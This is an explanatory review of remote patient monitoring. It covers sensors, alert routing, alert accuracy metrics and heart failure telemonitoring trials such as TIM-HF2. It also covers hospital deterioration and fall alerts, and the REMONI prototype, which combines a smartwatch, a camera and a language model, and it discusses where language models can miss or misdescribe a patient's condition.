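# Safety and reliability of multimodal language model agents in remote patient monitoring

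## How remote patient monitoring works and where a language model enters it

Remote patient monitoring means collecting health data from patients who are away from a clinician and reviewing the data so that someone can act on them. Clinics use it mainly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, heart failure, diabetes and lung disease, and also during pregnancy and after surgery. NASA developed an early form in 1961 to monitor the Project Mercury astronauts. In most programmes today, a patient uses a scale or blood pressure cuff at home, the reading goes to a clinic, and a nurse calls if it looks abnormal.

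Since about 2024, researchers and companies have begun to add multimodal language models to remote patient monitoring. These models accept images, video, audio or sensor data as well as text, and they answer in ordinary sentences. Monitoring programmes collect more readings than clinicians can look at, and a model that considers a patient's whole record before judging a reading might sort them better than a fixed limit can. But the model may also miss an emergency, add more needless alerts, or give a fluent but wrong description of the patient's condition.

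### From the sensor to the caregiver

*How can I use remote patient monitoring?*, a patient guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists scales, blood pressure devices, glucose meters, pulse oximeters and smartwatches among the common devices. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. An ECG patch sticks to the chest and records the heart's electrical activity, sometimes for days. Some experimental systems add a camera in the room. A blood pressure cuff or scale gives one reading when the patient remembers to use it, while a watch or patch records continuously.

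A woman with heart failure might clip on her oximeter one morning and see a reading of 88%, when a healthy person's is usually 95% or more. The reading may be wrong, because a cold finger or a moving hand can lower it. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models*, point out that wearable readings vary with the device's position, the wearer's body and the surroundings, and that collections of text or photographs have no equivalent variation.

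The reading then has to reach the clinic. VCU Health's *What You Need to Know About Remote Patient Monitoring* describes devices that connect by Bluetooth to an app on the patient's phone or on a tablet that the programme provides. With other devices, the patient types the reading into an app or a web portal. A flat battery, a lost connection or a typing error can stop or corrupt the reading before anyone at the clinic sees it.

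At the far end, software performs the detection. Many programmes use a threshold rule, which raises an alert when a reading leaves a set range, such as an oxygen level below 90%. Continuous signals need something more complex, such as a trained classifier that searches an ECG for irregular rhythms. Both methods need data, so if the woman had left her oximeter in a drawer, a rule that only checks numbers would not have raised an alert.

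Whether an oxygen saturation of 88% is an emergency depends on the patient. Somebody with advanced lung disease may have that reading every morning, but the same reading may mean fluid in the lungs in somebody who left hospital last week at 96%. To judge the urgency, a nurse opens the record and looks for the patient's usual level, medicines and last admission. This takes time, and several of the language model systems are designed for this step.

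Then the alert has to reach a person. IHE's *PCD Profile Alert Communication Management Overview*, a specification from an initiative that gets equipment from different makers to exchange messages, splits delivery among three pieces of software. An alert reporter passes on the alarm from the device, an alert manager works out whom to notify and how, and an alert communicator sends the message to that person's phone or pager. The specification covers physiological alarms, such as a heart rate outside its safe range, and technical alarms, such as an ECG lead that has come off the patient. Without technical alarms, a disconnected patient could be mistaken for one whose readings are within the safe range.

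Sending an alert to a phone doesn't ensure that anyone responds. A two-way device can return an acknowledgement, and if none arrives, the alert can go to somebody else. IHE includes this escalation to eliminate what it calls notification "black holes". Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, describe a hospital case, with no language model involved, in which monitoring detected the problem but acknowledgement failed. A 78-year-old woman wore a heart monitor that a technician watched from another part of the hospital. He saw her heart rate falling and telephoned the ward. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the ward put him on hold, and her heart stopped while he waited. He rang again and nobody answered. He wondered whether the staff were already with her, or whether the trace was misleading. By then the nurse had found her without a pulse, and resuscitation failed.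 Sandau and Funk call for a communication process with named backups that ends only when somebody has assessed the patient.

The response to an alert may be a phone call, a request to repeat the reading, a visit or a change of medicine, depending on who receives it. A caregiver may be a nurse, a doctor, a monitoring technician or a relative. A daughter who lives next door, for example, can quickly check on her mother but cannot change her prescription. HHS warns patients that these devices "are not emergency tools" and that they should call 911 themselves in an emergency.

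### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to follow. The World Health Organization's guidance *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* defines multimodal models as systems that can accept one or more types of data and generate diverse outputs. Engineers usually call a model that accepts images or video as well as text a vision-language model.

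Sensor data fit awkwardly into such a program. A word has a beginning and an end, and a pulse trace does not. Cai and colleagues sort the ways around this into four:

- Prompting writes the readings out as text ("heart rate 71, 73, 70") and leaves the model to work with the digits.
- Tokenization cuts the signal into discrete units that the model can process much as it processes words.
- Alignment uses a separate encoder for the signal and maps its output into the same numerical space as text, so that a stretch of ECG lands near a written description of it.
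- In the agent approach, the language model coordinates other programs, which can do the signal analysis for it.

An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and calls software tools to fetch data or act. With the 88% reading, an agent might request thirty days of oxygen levels, find a steady fall, request the medicine list and the notes of the last phone call, and only then write a verdict. A fixed pipeline would fetch the same items in the same order for every patient. Because an agent chooses what to fetch, it may never request the discharge letter, and its verdict may sound just as certain without it. Tools remove one source of error, since a conventional program can compute an average heart rate more dependably than a language model working through a long string of digits, but the model can still misreport the result.

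### Five jobs, and what a mistake does in each

The most direct use of a language model in remote monitoring is to describe the patient. *REMONI* (Ho, Kharrat and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that combines a smartwatch, a camera and a language model so that a doctor or nurse can ask what the patient is doing and how he seems. If the model reports that a patient is resting when he has collapsed beside the bed, the nurse who asked has less reason to check on him than if she had never asked.

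A summary condenses a day or a week of data into a paragraph. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, distinguish omissions from hallucinations, which are claims that match no fact in the data. A doctor may miss a night of low oxygen if the summary omits it, or order an unnecessary test or drug if the summary reports one that didn't happen.

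A model can also judge an alert that other software has raised. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses one to assess how urgent a heart rhythm alert is. A model in this position runs only after another component has found a possible abnormality, so it cannot catch events that the component missed. If staff act on its ratings, it can delay the response to a true alert until the next day by rating it too low. If it rates every alert as urgent, staff still have to sort through all of them themselves.

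Ranking readings by urgency is a larger task because it includes readings that have not triggered an alarm. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung et al., 2026) presents Sentinel, an agent that ranks home readings this way. Such a model may catch a reading that is within the normal range but alarming for that patient. It can also make a mistake on any reading it ranks. If it ranks a sick patient too low or a healthy patient too high, the clinic calls people who are well while someone who needs care waits.

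The remaining job is contacting the patient. *RECOVER* (Yang, Lu and Das Swain, 2025) describes a conversational agent for people recovering from gastrointestinal cancer surgery and a dashboard for clinical staff. In *VitalDiagnosis* (2026), an abnormal reading from a wearable device triggers a few questions to the patient, followed by triage. Mistakes here can reach the patient before any clinician sees them. A patient with an infected wound may stay at home if the model fails to ask about fever or reassures her.

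One system often does several of these jobs in sequence, so an error in one carries into the next. A wrong description enters the summary, which is then used as evidence for the ranking.

### How researchers score alerts

To score a system, researchers must compare its output with a reference standard, which may be the judgement of a panel of doctors, a measurement from a better instrument or a written rule. Any error in the standard carries over into the score.

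Sensitivity is the share of true events that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. Both can look excellent while the alerts themselves are nearly worthless to the person who receives them. What the nurse cares about is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be true events, and this depends on how common the events are. With "sens" for sensitivity, "spec" for specificity and "prev" for prevalence, the share of readings that are true events:

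PPV = sens × prev / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

Suppose one reading in 1,000 is an emergency, and the system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. Among 100,000 readings there are 100 emergencies, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless readings, which is 4,995. The staff receive 5,090 alerts in total, and about one in 54 is real, which is a positive predictive value of 1.9%.

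Better sensitivity hardly helps. Even if the system caught all 100 emergencies, only 2.0% of its alerts would be real. Raising specificity to 99% would increase that share to 8.7%, and raising it to 99.9% would increase it to nearly half. Choosing sicker patients also helps. Where one reading in 20 is an emergency, half of the original system's alerts are real. A clinic therefore can't estimate its workload from a product sheet that gives sensitivity and specificity without the prevalence.

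False alerts per patient-day, the number of alerts without a true event that one patient produces in a day, measures that workload more closely. At 95% specificity, a patient who takes one reading a day produces a false alert about every 20 days, so a nurse with 200 such patients gets about ten a day. A watch that checks the pulse every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day, and at the same specificity per check, it would produce about 430 false alerts per patient. Designers avoid this by merging repeated alerts or by waiting until an abnormality persists. Specificity per ten-second check therefore cannot be compared with specificity per daily reading, nor can sensitivities be compared when one study counts single readings and another counts whole episodes of illness.

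For systems that sort cases into several levels, researchers count under-triage (rating a case as less urgent than the reference judgement) and over-triage (rating it as more urgent). Kim and colleagues argue that, at scale, over-triage may be as dangerous as under-triage, because it recreates the flood of alerts that the system was meant to reduce.

They fear alarm fatigue, in which staff who receive many alerts that need no action respond more slowly or not at all. Sandau and Funk trace it both to false alarms and to alarms that are accurate but clinically irrelevant. Accurate but irrelevant alarms complicate the arithmetic above, because they may count as successes in a study's positive predictive value and still add to a nurse's fatigue.

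Language models should also be evaluated for hallucinated patient states, which are statements about a patient's condition that the data do not support. A model that writes that oxygen is low when the oximeter reads 96% has hallucinated, but a model that reports an incorrect oximeter reading of 88% has not, because the error is in the measurement.

Such a statement does most harm when nobody checks it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss trouble because no machine has alerted them to it. The telemetry case may be an example of the second error. The nurse found the patient six hours after her first assessment, and Sandau and Funk suspect that staff can come to treat a monitor as a substitute for closer observation. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of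 *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this bias.

### Why a silent failure is harder to notice

False alerts are easier to notice than missed emergencies. After a false alert, a nurse calls and finds that the patient is fine, and someone records the error or at least complains. A missed emergency produces no message or call, so the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who is well. Without a technical alarm, it also looks the same when the patient isn't wearing the watch.

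In the worked example, the system misses five emergencies among 94,910 unflagged readings, or about one in 19,000. No clinic reads through 19,000 normal results to find one missed emergency. Staff discover the miss later, if at all, when the patient is in hospital and someone checks her earlier readings. This probably skews how staff adjust a system over time. They have to deal with every false alert, so they are under pressure to widen the limits or instruct the model to escalate less. They then see fewer false alerts, but any rise in missed emergencies goes unrecorded.

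When a threshold rule doesn't trigger an alarm, anyone can check why afterwards, for example because the reading was 91% and the limit was 90%. A language model may give plausible reasons for rating a reading as harmless, but it can rate the same reading differently if someone runs it again. To find misses, an operator has to send test alarms down the whole chain and have clinicians review readings that the system didn't flag. At one miss in 19,000, a random sample would have to be very large, so the reviewers do better to start with patients who later came to harm.

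## What alerts did for patients and staff in heart failure trials and hospitals

Researchers counted deaths and hospital admissions in four heart failure trials (Tele-HF, BEAT-HF, TIM-HF and TIM-HF2) and in studies of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that hospitals use to find inpatients who are getting worse. None of these systems used a language model, but the outcomes are relevant to language models because a study that compares a model's ratings with doctors' ratings can show that the ratings are accurate, but not that they helped anyone live longer.

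In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, and fluid collects in the legs and lungs. A patient may gain several kilograms of fluid before she struggles to breathe. Doctors therefore hoped that daily weighing would give them time to adjust her medicines and keep her out of hospital.

### Four trials of monitoring at home

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of Tele-HF, a trial at 33 cardiology practices in the United States. The trial enrolled 1,653 people who had been in hospital with heart failure in the previous 30 days, and randomly assigned half of them to telephone an automated system every day. A recorded voice asked about symptoms and weight, and patients answered on the keypad. Certain answers raised a flag. A coordinator at the patient's practice reviewed the answers every weekday, and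 the practice had to contact each flagged patient and document its response. Staff at Yale checked the documentation every two or three weeks and followed up with practices that had left a flag unanswered. After 180 days, about half of each group had returned to hospital or died.

BEAT-HF was designed to fix the likely weaknesses of Tele-HF. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial, which enrolled 1,437 patients aged 50 or over at six academic medical centres in California. A nurse taught the monitored patients about their illness before they went home, and nurses at a central call centre then coached them in nine scheduled calls over six months. These patients also had a wireless scale and a blood pressure monitor that sent daily readings. When a reading crossed a threshold, a call centre nurse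 phoned the patient to look for the cause. If the symptoms were worrying, the nurse notified the patient's doctor or told the patient to call 911.

Readmissions within 180 days were no less common in the monitored group. Fewer monitored patients died in the first 30 days, but Ong and colleagues attributed this to deaths in hospital soon after randomisation, which home monitoring is unlikely to have affected. Monitored patients also reported a better quality of life at six months (28.5 versus 32.6 on a 105-point scale where lower is better). Only 796 of the 1,437 patients answered that survey, so the difference may reflect which patients were well enough or willing to reply.

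In TIM-HF, the first of two trials led by the Berlin cardiologist Friedrich Koehler, doctors directed the response. *Impact of remote telemedical management on mortality and hospitalizations in ambulatory patients* gives the results for 710 people with stable heart failure, half of whom sent ECG, blood pressure and weight measurements to telemedical centres by mobile phone. The equipment could also stream a continuous ECG and oxygen level in an emergency, according to *Studies*, a HealthExec news report on the trial. Over a median of 26 months, deaths were about as common with monitoring as without it.

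The second trial, *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018), recruited 1,571 patients across Germany. Each monitored patient sent weight, blood pressure, heart rate, heart rhythm, oxygen saturation and a self-rating of health once a day. Software helped the centre in Berlin put high-risk patients first, partly using a blood marker that doctors measured every three months. Four doctors and five nurses staffed the centre from 8 am to 4 pm every day. Overnight, one doctor was on call at the centre and another at home. The doctors could change a patient's medicines, admit the patient to hospital or ask a local doctor to do an examination. Nurses also interviewed every patient by telephone once a month.

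In the analysis, 61 of the 765 monitored patients died, compared with 89 of the 773 who received usual care. If monitoring caused the whole difference, monitoring about 28 patients for a year would prevent one death. The main measure was days lost, which counts days in hospital for unplanned cardiovascular admissions and days of follow-up lost to death. Most of the improvement came from fewer deaths. Monitored patients spent fewer days in hospital for heart failure, but the difference in days lost to all unplanned cardiovascular admissions was too small to distinguish from chance.

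The table compares the four trials, with the monitored group first in each pair of figures. A hazard ratio compares the two groups' death rates, and a value below 1 means the rate was lower in the monitored group. If the 95% confidence interval (CI) includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Trial | Patients and follow-up | Who responded | Main outcome | Hazard ratio for death (95% CI) |
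|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF | 1,653 for 180 days | Staff of the patient's cardiology practice, on weekdays | Readmission or death: 52.3% and 51.5% | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.30) |
| BEAT-HF | 1,437 for 180 days | Nurses at a call centre | Readmission: 50.8% and 49.2% | 0.85 (0.64 to 1.13), adjusted |
| TIM-HF | 710 for a median of 26 months | Doctors at telemedical centres | Death from any cause | 0.97 (0.67 to 1.41) |
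| TIM-HF2 | 1,538 for up to 393 days | Doctors and nurses, day and night | Days lost per year: 17.8 and 24.2 | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.96) |

The TIM-HF2 mortality result is a little fragile. Twenty-five people randomly assigned to monitoring never started it, and Koehler and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Another 37 monitored patients quit early, compared with 15 in the other group. When Koehler and colleagues followed everyone in the analysis to day 393, including those who quit, the hazard ratio was 0.74 (0.54 to 1.02). The estimate hardly changed, but the interval now includes 1.

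### Did the response make the difference?

Kim and colleagues, who built the Sentinel agent, share the common view that the earlier trials failed because the data overwhelmed staff who had no set procedure for responding, and that TIM-HF2 succeeded because doctors were on duty at all hours and could act. Koehler has also called the round-the-clock centre "a key element" of the programme (Healio, 2018). This explanation suits Kim and colleagues, who are affiliated with the monitoring company AnsibleHealth and present Sentinel as a cheaper way to provide what TIM-HF2 provided.

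How staff respond to alerts probably matters. Home scales and blood pressure cuffs detect trouble later than implanted sensors do, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *e-Health in cardiology*, so someone should review the readings the same day. In Tele-HF, an answer given on Friday evening was not reviewed until Monday. Years earlier, Chaudhry's group had run a small trial in which one skilled, motivated nurse managed the patients, and readmissions fell by 44 percentage points. They built Tele-HF partly to find out whether an automated system could achieve the same result without her, but it did not. Small trials often exaggerate benefits, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

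The claim that data overwhelmed the staff is harder to support. Tele-HF produced 29,163 flags, or 35 per monitored patient over six months. But a few patients produced many of them, and the median was 21, less than one a week. The average practice had only 25 monitored patients, who would have raised about five flags a day in total even if all were monitored at the same time. In BEAT-HF, 18,531 readings crossed a threshold, or about 20 a day over the life of the trial, and the call centre had at least five nurses. These alerts took real work to handle, but the numbers don't look overwhelming. Neither trial's paper gives response times, so it is unclear whether staff became slower as the flags accumulated.

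Clinicians in these trials did have ways to respond to alerts. In Tele-HF, cardiologists reviewed the flags and then changed medicines, gave advice about diet and arranged office visits. Kim and colleagues are right that practices had no standard procedure for choosing among these responses, and Chaudhry and colleagues admit that clinicians did not record their decisions systematically. BEAT-HF had a protocol that required nurses to call about every reading over the threshold, but the intervention still did not reduce readmissions.

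The explanation fits the evidence better if "response" means a doctor who can change the treatment at once. The BEAT-HF nurses worked separately from the patients' own doctors and had to pass problems on to them. In TIM-HF2, the centre's staff changed medicines themselves 3,546 times, and Koehler and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from these adjustments. The trial's blood tests only weakly support this. NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, fell by 25% in the monitored group and 19% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

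TIM-HF is the main evidence against crediting doctor-directed responses with lower mortality, because doctors directed the response in that trial too and mortality did not change. Both TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 had an emergency service that patients could call, and *Is 24/7 Remote Patient Management in Heart Failure Necessary?* pools the results of those calls. The doctors sent 202 callers to hospital and advised 177 to stay at home, and all 177 were alive a week later. Hospitals confirmed 83% of the telephone diagnoses. So both trials offered a competent emergency response, but only TIM-HF2 found fewer deaths.

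The clearest difference between TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 was the choice of patients. TIM-HF had shown no benefit overall, but people without major depression who had recently been in hospital with heart failure seemed to do better. Koehler and colleagues designed TIM-HF2 around that subgroup. They accepted only patients admitted with heart failure in the past year, and excluded anyone with major depression, on dialysis or awaiting certain heart procedures. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, called the population "highly selected". A new trial is a much better test of a subgroup finding than another look at the old data, so the result supports selection as an explanation for the trials' different outcomes. But Koehler and colleagues also improved the programme, for instance by using the blood marker to rank patients, and nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

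A recent admission can't be the whole explanation, because everyone in Tele-HF and BEAT-HF had also just been in hospital. Their monitoring may even have started too soon after discharge. Patients in TIM-HF2 had left hospital three months earlier on average, while those in the American trials were in their first weeks at home, when many readmissions have causes that a scale cannot detect. Ong and colleagues also note that weight is a poor guide to the pressures inside a failing heart, so a warning based on weight may come too late for a faster response to help, or not come at all.

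Patients in TIM-HF2 also used monitoring far more regularly than those in BEAT-HF and Tele-HF. In TIM-HF2, 97% of patients sent data on at least 70% of days, and the centre contacted anyone who missed a transmission within 24 hours. In BEAT-HF, only 55% sent data on more than half of the days in the first month. In Tele-HF, 14% never used the system, and by the last week only 55% were calling at least three times a week. TIM-HF2 excluded people with depression, which may have helped, since depressed patients often find daily routines hard to keep up. Yet regular use alone did not reduce deaths in TIM-HF, where 81% of patients met a similar standard.

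The choice of outcome also matters. Tele-HF and BEAT-HF counted readmissions, so a readmission counted against monitoring even if a nurse had correctly sent the patient to hospital in time to prevent something worse. Koehler and colleagues counted days instead, because they expected monitoring to cause some admissions and hoped that these would be short. The centre in Berlin ordered 70 unplanned admissions itself. HCPLive reported a similar pattern in a later American trial by David Asch and colleagues, in which monitoring didn't significantly change readmissions or deaths, but monitored patients spent slightly fewer days in hospital. The choice of outcome can't explain the results for deaths, because all the trials counted deaths in the same way.

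Finally, the trials may differ less than they seem to. Their hazard ratios, 0.97 in TIM-HF and 0.70 in TIM-HF2, both have wide confidence intervals. The difference between the log hazard ratios is 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.25. If the two programmes had the same effect, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in five.

On this evidence, a prompt response by someone who can treat the patient is probably necessary but has not been enough by itself. Kim and colleagues note that the benefit of TIM-HF2 disappeared within a year of the programme stopping, which suggests that patients needed the continuing service and had not just learned to look after themselves. To find out which part of the service mattered, researchers would have to give similar patients the same devices and randomise only who answers the alerts. None of the four trials did this. A language model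 that sorts readings well would replace some of the sorting in the Berlin centre, but a clinic would still need a doctor who can change a prescription at night.

### How many alerts staff receive, and how many they dismiss

The Berlin centre received 1,026,078 readings. Its staff reviewed patients' cases 38,694 times and contacted patients to check a reading 4,324 times, or about once for every 237 readings. The median patient got four such calls in a year. In Tele-HF, the practice was supposed to contact the median patient about 21 flags in six months. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one call may have dealt with several flags, but staff in the more successful programme seem to have contacted patients about their readings much less often. This fits Kim and colleagues' view that filtering matters, though in Berlin people did much of the filtering, using software to help decide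 which patients to look at first.

The monitoring centre needed a lot of staff. It monitored an average of roughly 160 patients at a time over the nearly five years of the trial. If the nine daytime staff worked only on the trial, each had about 18 patients, and there were also doctors on call at night. NIHR's *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a commentary from Britain's public funder of health research, warns that such a service is likely to be expensive. It also notes that Koehler and colleagues give little detail about usual care in the comparison group, so a health system with better or worse routine care might not get the same benefit.

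A programme with fewer staff has to handle far more alerts per staff member. A nurse with 200 patients would get 39 flags a day at Tele-HF's rate, and 29 at the rate in BEAT-HF, where 8.4% of readings crossed a threshold. Replacing the thresholds with a language model won't necessarily reduce the number. Sentinel flagged about 31% of the readings in its test for contact within a day, though with different patients and different criteria for a call.

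Staff dismiss many of the alerts they get. Kim and colleagues cite research in which only 15% of alerts were clinically relevant, and studies in which clinicians overrode (dismissed without taking the action called for) between 37.9% and 59.6% of alerts from remote monitoring and decision-support software. Clinicians may be right to override these alerts, so a high override rate does not prove alarm fatigue, though it is often cited as proof. If only 15% of alerts deserve action, a clinician who made no mistakes would override 85% of them. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers would have to show that clinicians respond worse to true alerts as the number of false ones rises.

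The only fatigue that researchers measured in Tele-HF was among patients. Of those who used the system at all, 90% were calling regularly in the first week and 55% in the last, despite automated reminders and then calls from staff. Alerts may therefore drop simply because patients have stopped sending readings.

Figures published by companies need more caution. AMC Health (2026), an American monitoring company, reported that under its older threshold rules only 24% of red alerts were accompanied by evidence of clinical deterioration, although its nurses had to deal with all of them. The figure comes from a press release for the product that will replace those rules, which uses machine learning to look for patterns over several days. AMC Health expects the new product to raise the positive predictive value "by nearly 20%" and to cut the number of alerts by 45%, with outcomes as good as before.

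Whether that would be safe depends on what "20%" means, and the release could be read in two ways. Suppose the old rules produce 1,000 red alerts, of which 240 are true, and the new system produces 550. If the positive predictive value rises by a fifth of its old value, from 24% to about 29%, only about 158 of the 550 alerts are true, and the new system misses a third of the patients who were getting worse. If it rises by 20 percentage points, to 44%, about 242 are true and no such patients are missed. The release's numbers are projections, and the company says it has not yet compared the new system with control groups.

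### Automatic calls to a rapid response team

Hospitals have tried to make the response to an alert depend less on whether a busy nurse acts on it. The Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score built into Epic's patient record software, estimates the risk that an inpatient will soon get much worse. In many hospitals, a nurse or doctor who sees a high score decides whether to call the rapid response team, a group with critical care skills who go to patients on ordinary wards. At 11 hospitals of the RWJBarnabas group in New Jersey, a high score triggered the call automatically.

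In *NEJM AI*, Nahass and colleagues compared outcomes before and after hospitals introduced automatic calls to rapid response teams. Among high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Cheng (2026) rates the evidence "good", the second level on a rating scale, in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

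There was one fewer death for every 22 high-risk patients, which is a large fall. If the automatic calls caused it, they may be more valuable than any of the home monitoring programmes. But Nahass and colleagues compared two periods, so the result includes the effects of anything else that changed between them. The hospitals may have hired more nurses, improved their treatment of sepsis or admitted fewer people with severe infections. Mortality may have been falling already, in which case part of the drop would have happened without the new system.

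The definition of "high-risk" can also affect the result. If staff start recording vital signs more often because they know the score can trigger a team visit, more patients with mild illness may reach the high-risk threshold at some point. The high-risk group then contains healthier people, and the percentage who die falls even if no one has been saved. Team visits may also change where people die. A visit to a dying patient often leads to a conversation about what treatment she wants, and if she then moves to a hospice, her death no longer counts as an inpatient death.

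Researchers can address some of this by adjusting for patients' illnesses or tracking mortality month by month. Randomising the order in which hospitals start would be more convincing. With 11 hospitals, some would have switched while others had not, so a general improvement in care would appear in both groups.

The extra activations, about 12 for every 100 high-risk patients, also take up staff time. If each visit occupies three people for half an hour, that adds about 18 hours of staff time per 100 patients, which is modest if lives depend on it. The timing matters more than the total, because team members often have their own patients in intensive care, and someone has to look after them during a call. At night, a small hospital may not have enough staff to cover two calls at once.

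An automatic call also removes the nurse's check on the score. A nurse who decides whether to call can ignore a high score caused by a typing error, but she can also ignore a correct one because the patient looks fine to her. The system at RWJBarnabas keeps correct scores from being ignored in this way, but it leads to more visits to people who don't need one. A language model placed between the score and the team might filter out some of those visits, but it could also stop a correct alert from reaching the team.

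### Fall alerts and the nurse who has to get there

Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, uses alerts that leave the nurse much less time. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) describes a sensor from the company VirtuSense that detects the movements people make before they get out of bed. The sensor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, although such products are often grouped with camera systems. The description mentions no language model, and recognising that someone is about to sit up doesn't require one. Researchers usually test vision-language models on falls that have already happened, so their accuracy would be poor evidence of how well this sensor works.

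When the sensor detects such a movement, the device plays a message that help is on the way and alerts the clinical staff. VirtuSense founder Deepak Gaddipati estimates that the warning comes 30 to 60 seconds before some patients get up. A nurse in the corridor can reach the bed in that time, but a nurse helping another patient in the bathroom probably can't, so the alert has to go to a backup.

Emory tried the system on one unit and recorded fewer falls and fewer falls with injury, then extended it to five more hospitals. Health Data Management doesn't give the numbers, so readers can't judge how large the improvement was or how much of it might be due to luck. On a single unit, a few falls more or less can change the rate considerably. Emory's staff called the work a quality-improvement project, meaning an effort to improve their own care rather than a controlled experiment. They refined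 how nurses used the sensor during the project, and this may have reduced falls as much as the sensor did. If they chose the first unit because it had many falls, the number would probably have dropped somewhat anyway.

Even a much larger study of fall rates wouldn't show what the nurse was doing when the alert came. *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), opens with a night shift in which a nurse called Susan has just stepped into room 403 to check on a patient. A virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, interrupts to send her to room 412, where someone is at risk of falling. The virtual nurse appears to be a person working elsewhere, since the "AI nurse" in the story is a separate program that helps to discharge patients. If Susan goes, she may prevent a fall, and the hospital's fall rate will reflect that, but no statistic will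 record the delay for the patient in 403.

Susan is fictional, but Wells and Park based her shift on the experiences of real nurses. They asked nurses in focus groups which tools they work with, added tools from industry and news sources, and refined the list at a workshop. This method is good at finding problems that a hospital's own project team might overlook, but it can't establish how common those problems are, because people who join a focus group on AI at work may have stronger feelings about it than their colleagues. The AI Now Institute is also openly critical. Wells and Park call "AI" a marketing term and describe its spread through nursing as "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert".

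Still, their account and the one from the industry both describe uncertainty about who is responsible. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Gaddipati said that when clinics began to receive fall-risk results from his company's product, questions arose about who should speak to the patient, what should happen next and who would be responsible if nobody did anything.

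Wells and Park disagree with the monitoring companies about staffing and reject the idea that nurses are in short supply. AMC Health presents its new alerts as a remedy for a shortage of clinicians, and Kim and colleagues argue that round-the-clock staffing like that of TIM-HF2 is too expensive to extend. If Wells and Park are right, a hospital could hire more nurses to answer alerts instead of buying software to reduce the burden of alerts, and a fair test of the software would compare the two options at the same cost.

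## REMONI, a prototype that joins a smartwatch, a camera and a language model

Ho and colleagues built the REMONI prototype at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Unlike the systems in the heart failure trials and hospitals, it has a language model, which answers typed questions from doctors and nurses. Separate programs check for falls and abnormal vital signs, so the emergency alerts don't depend on the model.

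The paper came out in October 2025, but the work is older. Its reference list includes web pages the team consulted in March 2024, and the first author wrote a master's thesis on a similar assistant that same year, *A Comprehensive Virtual Assistant for Remote Health Monitoring and Medical Support* (Ho, 2024).

### From the watch to the alert

The patient wears a Samsung Galaxy Watch 3, and a webcam films the room. An app on the watch sends acceleration and vital signs over Wi-Fi to a laptop, which serves as the "edge device", a computer that processes data close to the sensors instead of in a distant data centre.

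The laptop detects falls with a small neural network that Ho and colleagues trained on wrist movements. In a typical fall, the acceleration reading drops for a moment, jumps at the impact and then flattens out if the person lies still. The first part of the network, a convolutional neural network (CNN), picks out short patterns in the signal, such as the jump, and the second part, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), tracks their order. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the system treats a high number as a fall.

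The laptop also applies threshold rules to five vital signs. It raises an alert if any of them leaves these ranges:

- body temperature from 36.5 to 37.2°C
- heart rate from 60 to 100 beats per minute
- breathing rate from 12 to 20 breaths per minute at rest
- blood pressure from 90/60 to 120/80 mmHg
- oxygen saturation of at least 95%

When either check finds a problem, the laptop immediately contacts a web application on Amazon's cloud servers, which notifies the medical staff. Otherwise, the laptop uploads vital signs and images to cloud storage at intervals.

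### How the language model answers a question

If a nurse asks what a patient was doing at nine last night and what his heart rate was, a general language model first turns her question into a short structured request. The request specifies the patient, the dates and times, the vital signs she wants, and whether the answer needs a graph, a picture or a description of a picture.

Ordinary software then fetches the data, from the laptop if the nurse asked about the present and from cloud storage if she asked about the past. If she wants to know what the patient was doing, a vision-language model looks at an image and describes his activity and emotion. The software puts this description into a prompt with the patient's personal details, his vital signs and the nurse's question, and the general language model writes the reply.

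REMONI is a fixed pipeline, although Ho and colleagues call it an intelligent agent. Its fixed steps make it easier to test than a true agent, but an early mistake still carries through to the final reply. If the model puts the wrong date in the request, the nurse gets a real heart rate from the wrong night. If the vision model misreads the image, its description goes into the prompt beside the measured heart rate, and the model that writes the reply cannot check the description because it does not receive the image.

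### What the separate alert path protects

Emergency alerts go from the laptop to the staff without passing through a language model, so a model that hallucinates, refuses to answer or goes offline can't block them. An engineer can also test the threshold rules with a simple list of numbers.

The separate path is also faster. An alert took about 0.2 seconds to reach the caregiver from the laptop, while a description of a current image took 9.6 seconds on average over ten attempts. The alert's independence matters more than its speed, because ten seconds make little difference to a patient on the floor if a nurse needs several minutes to reach him.

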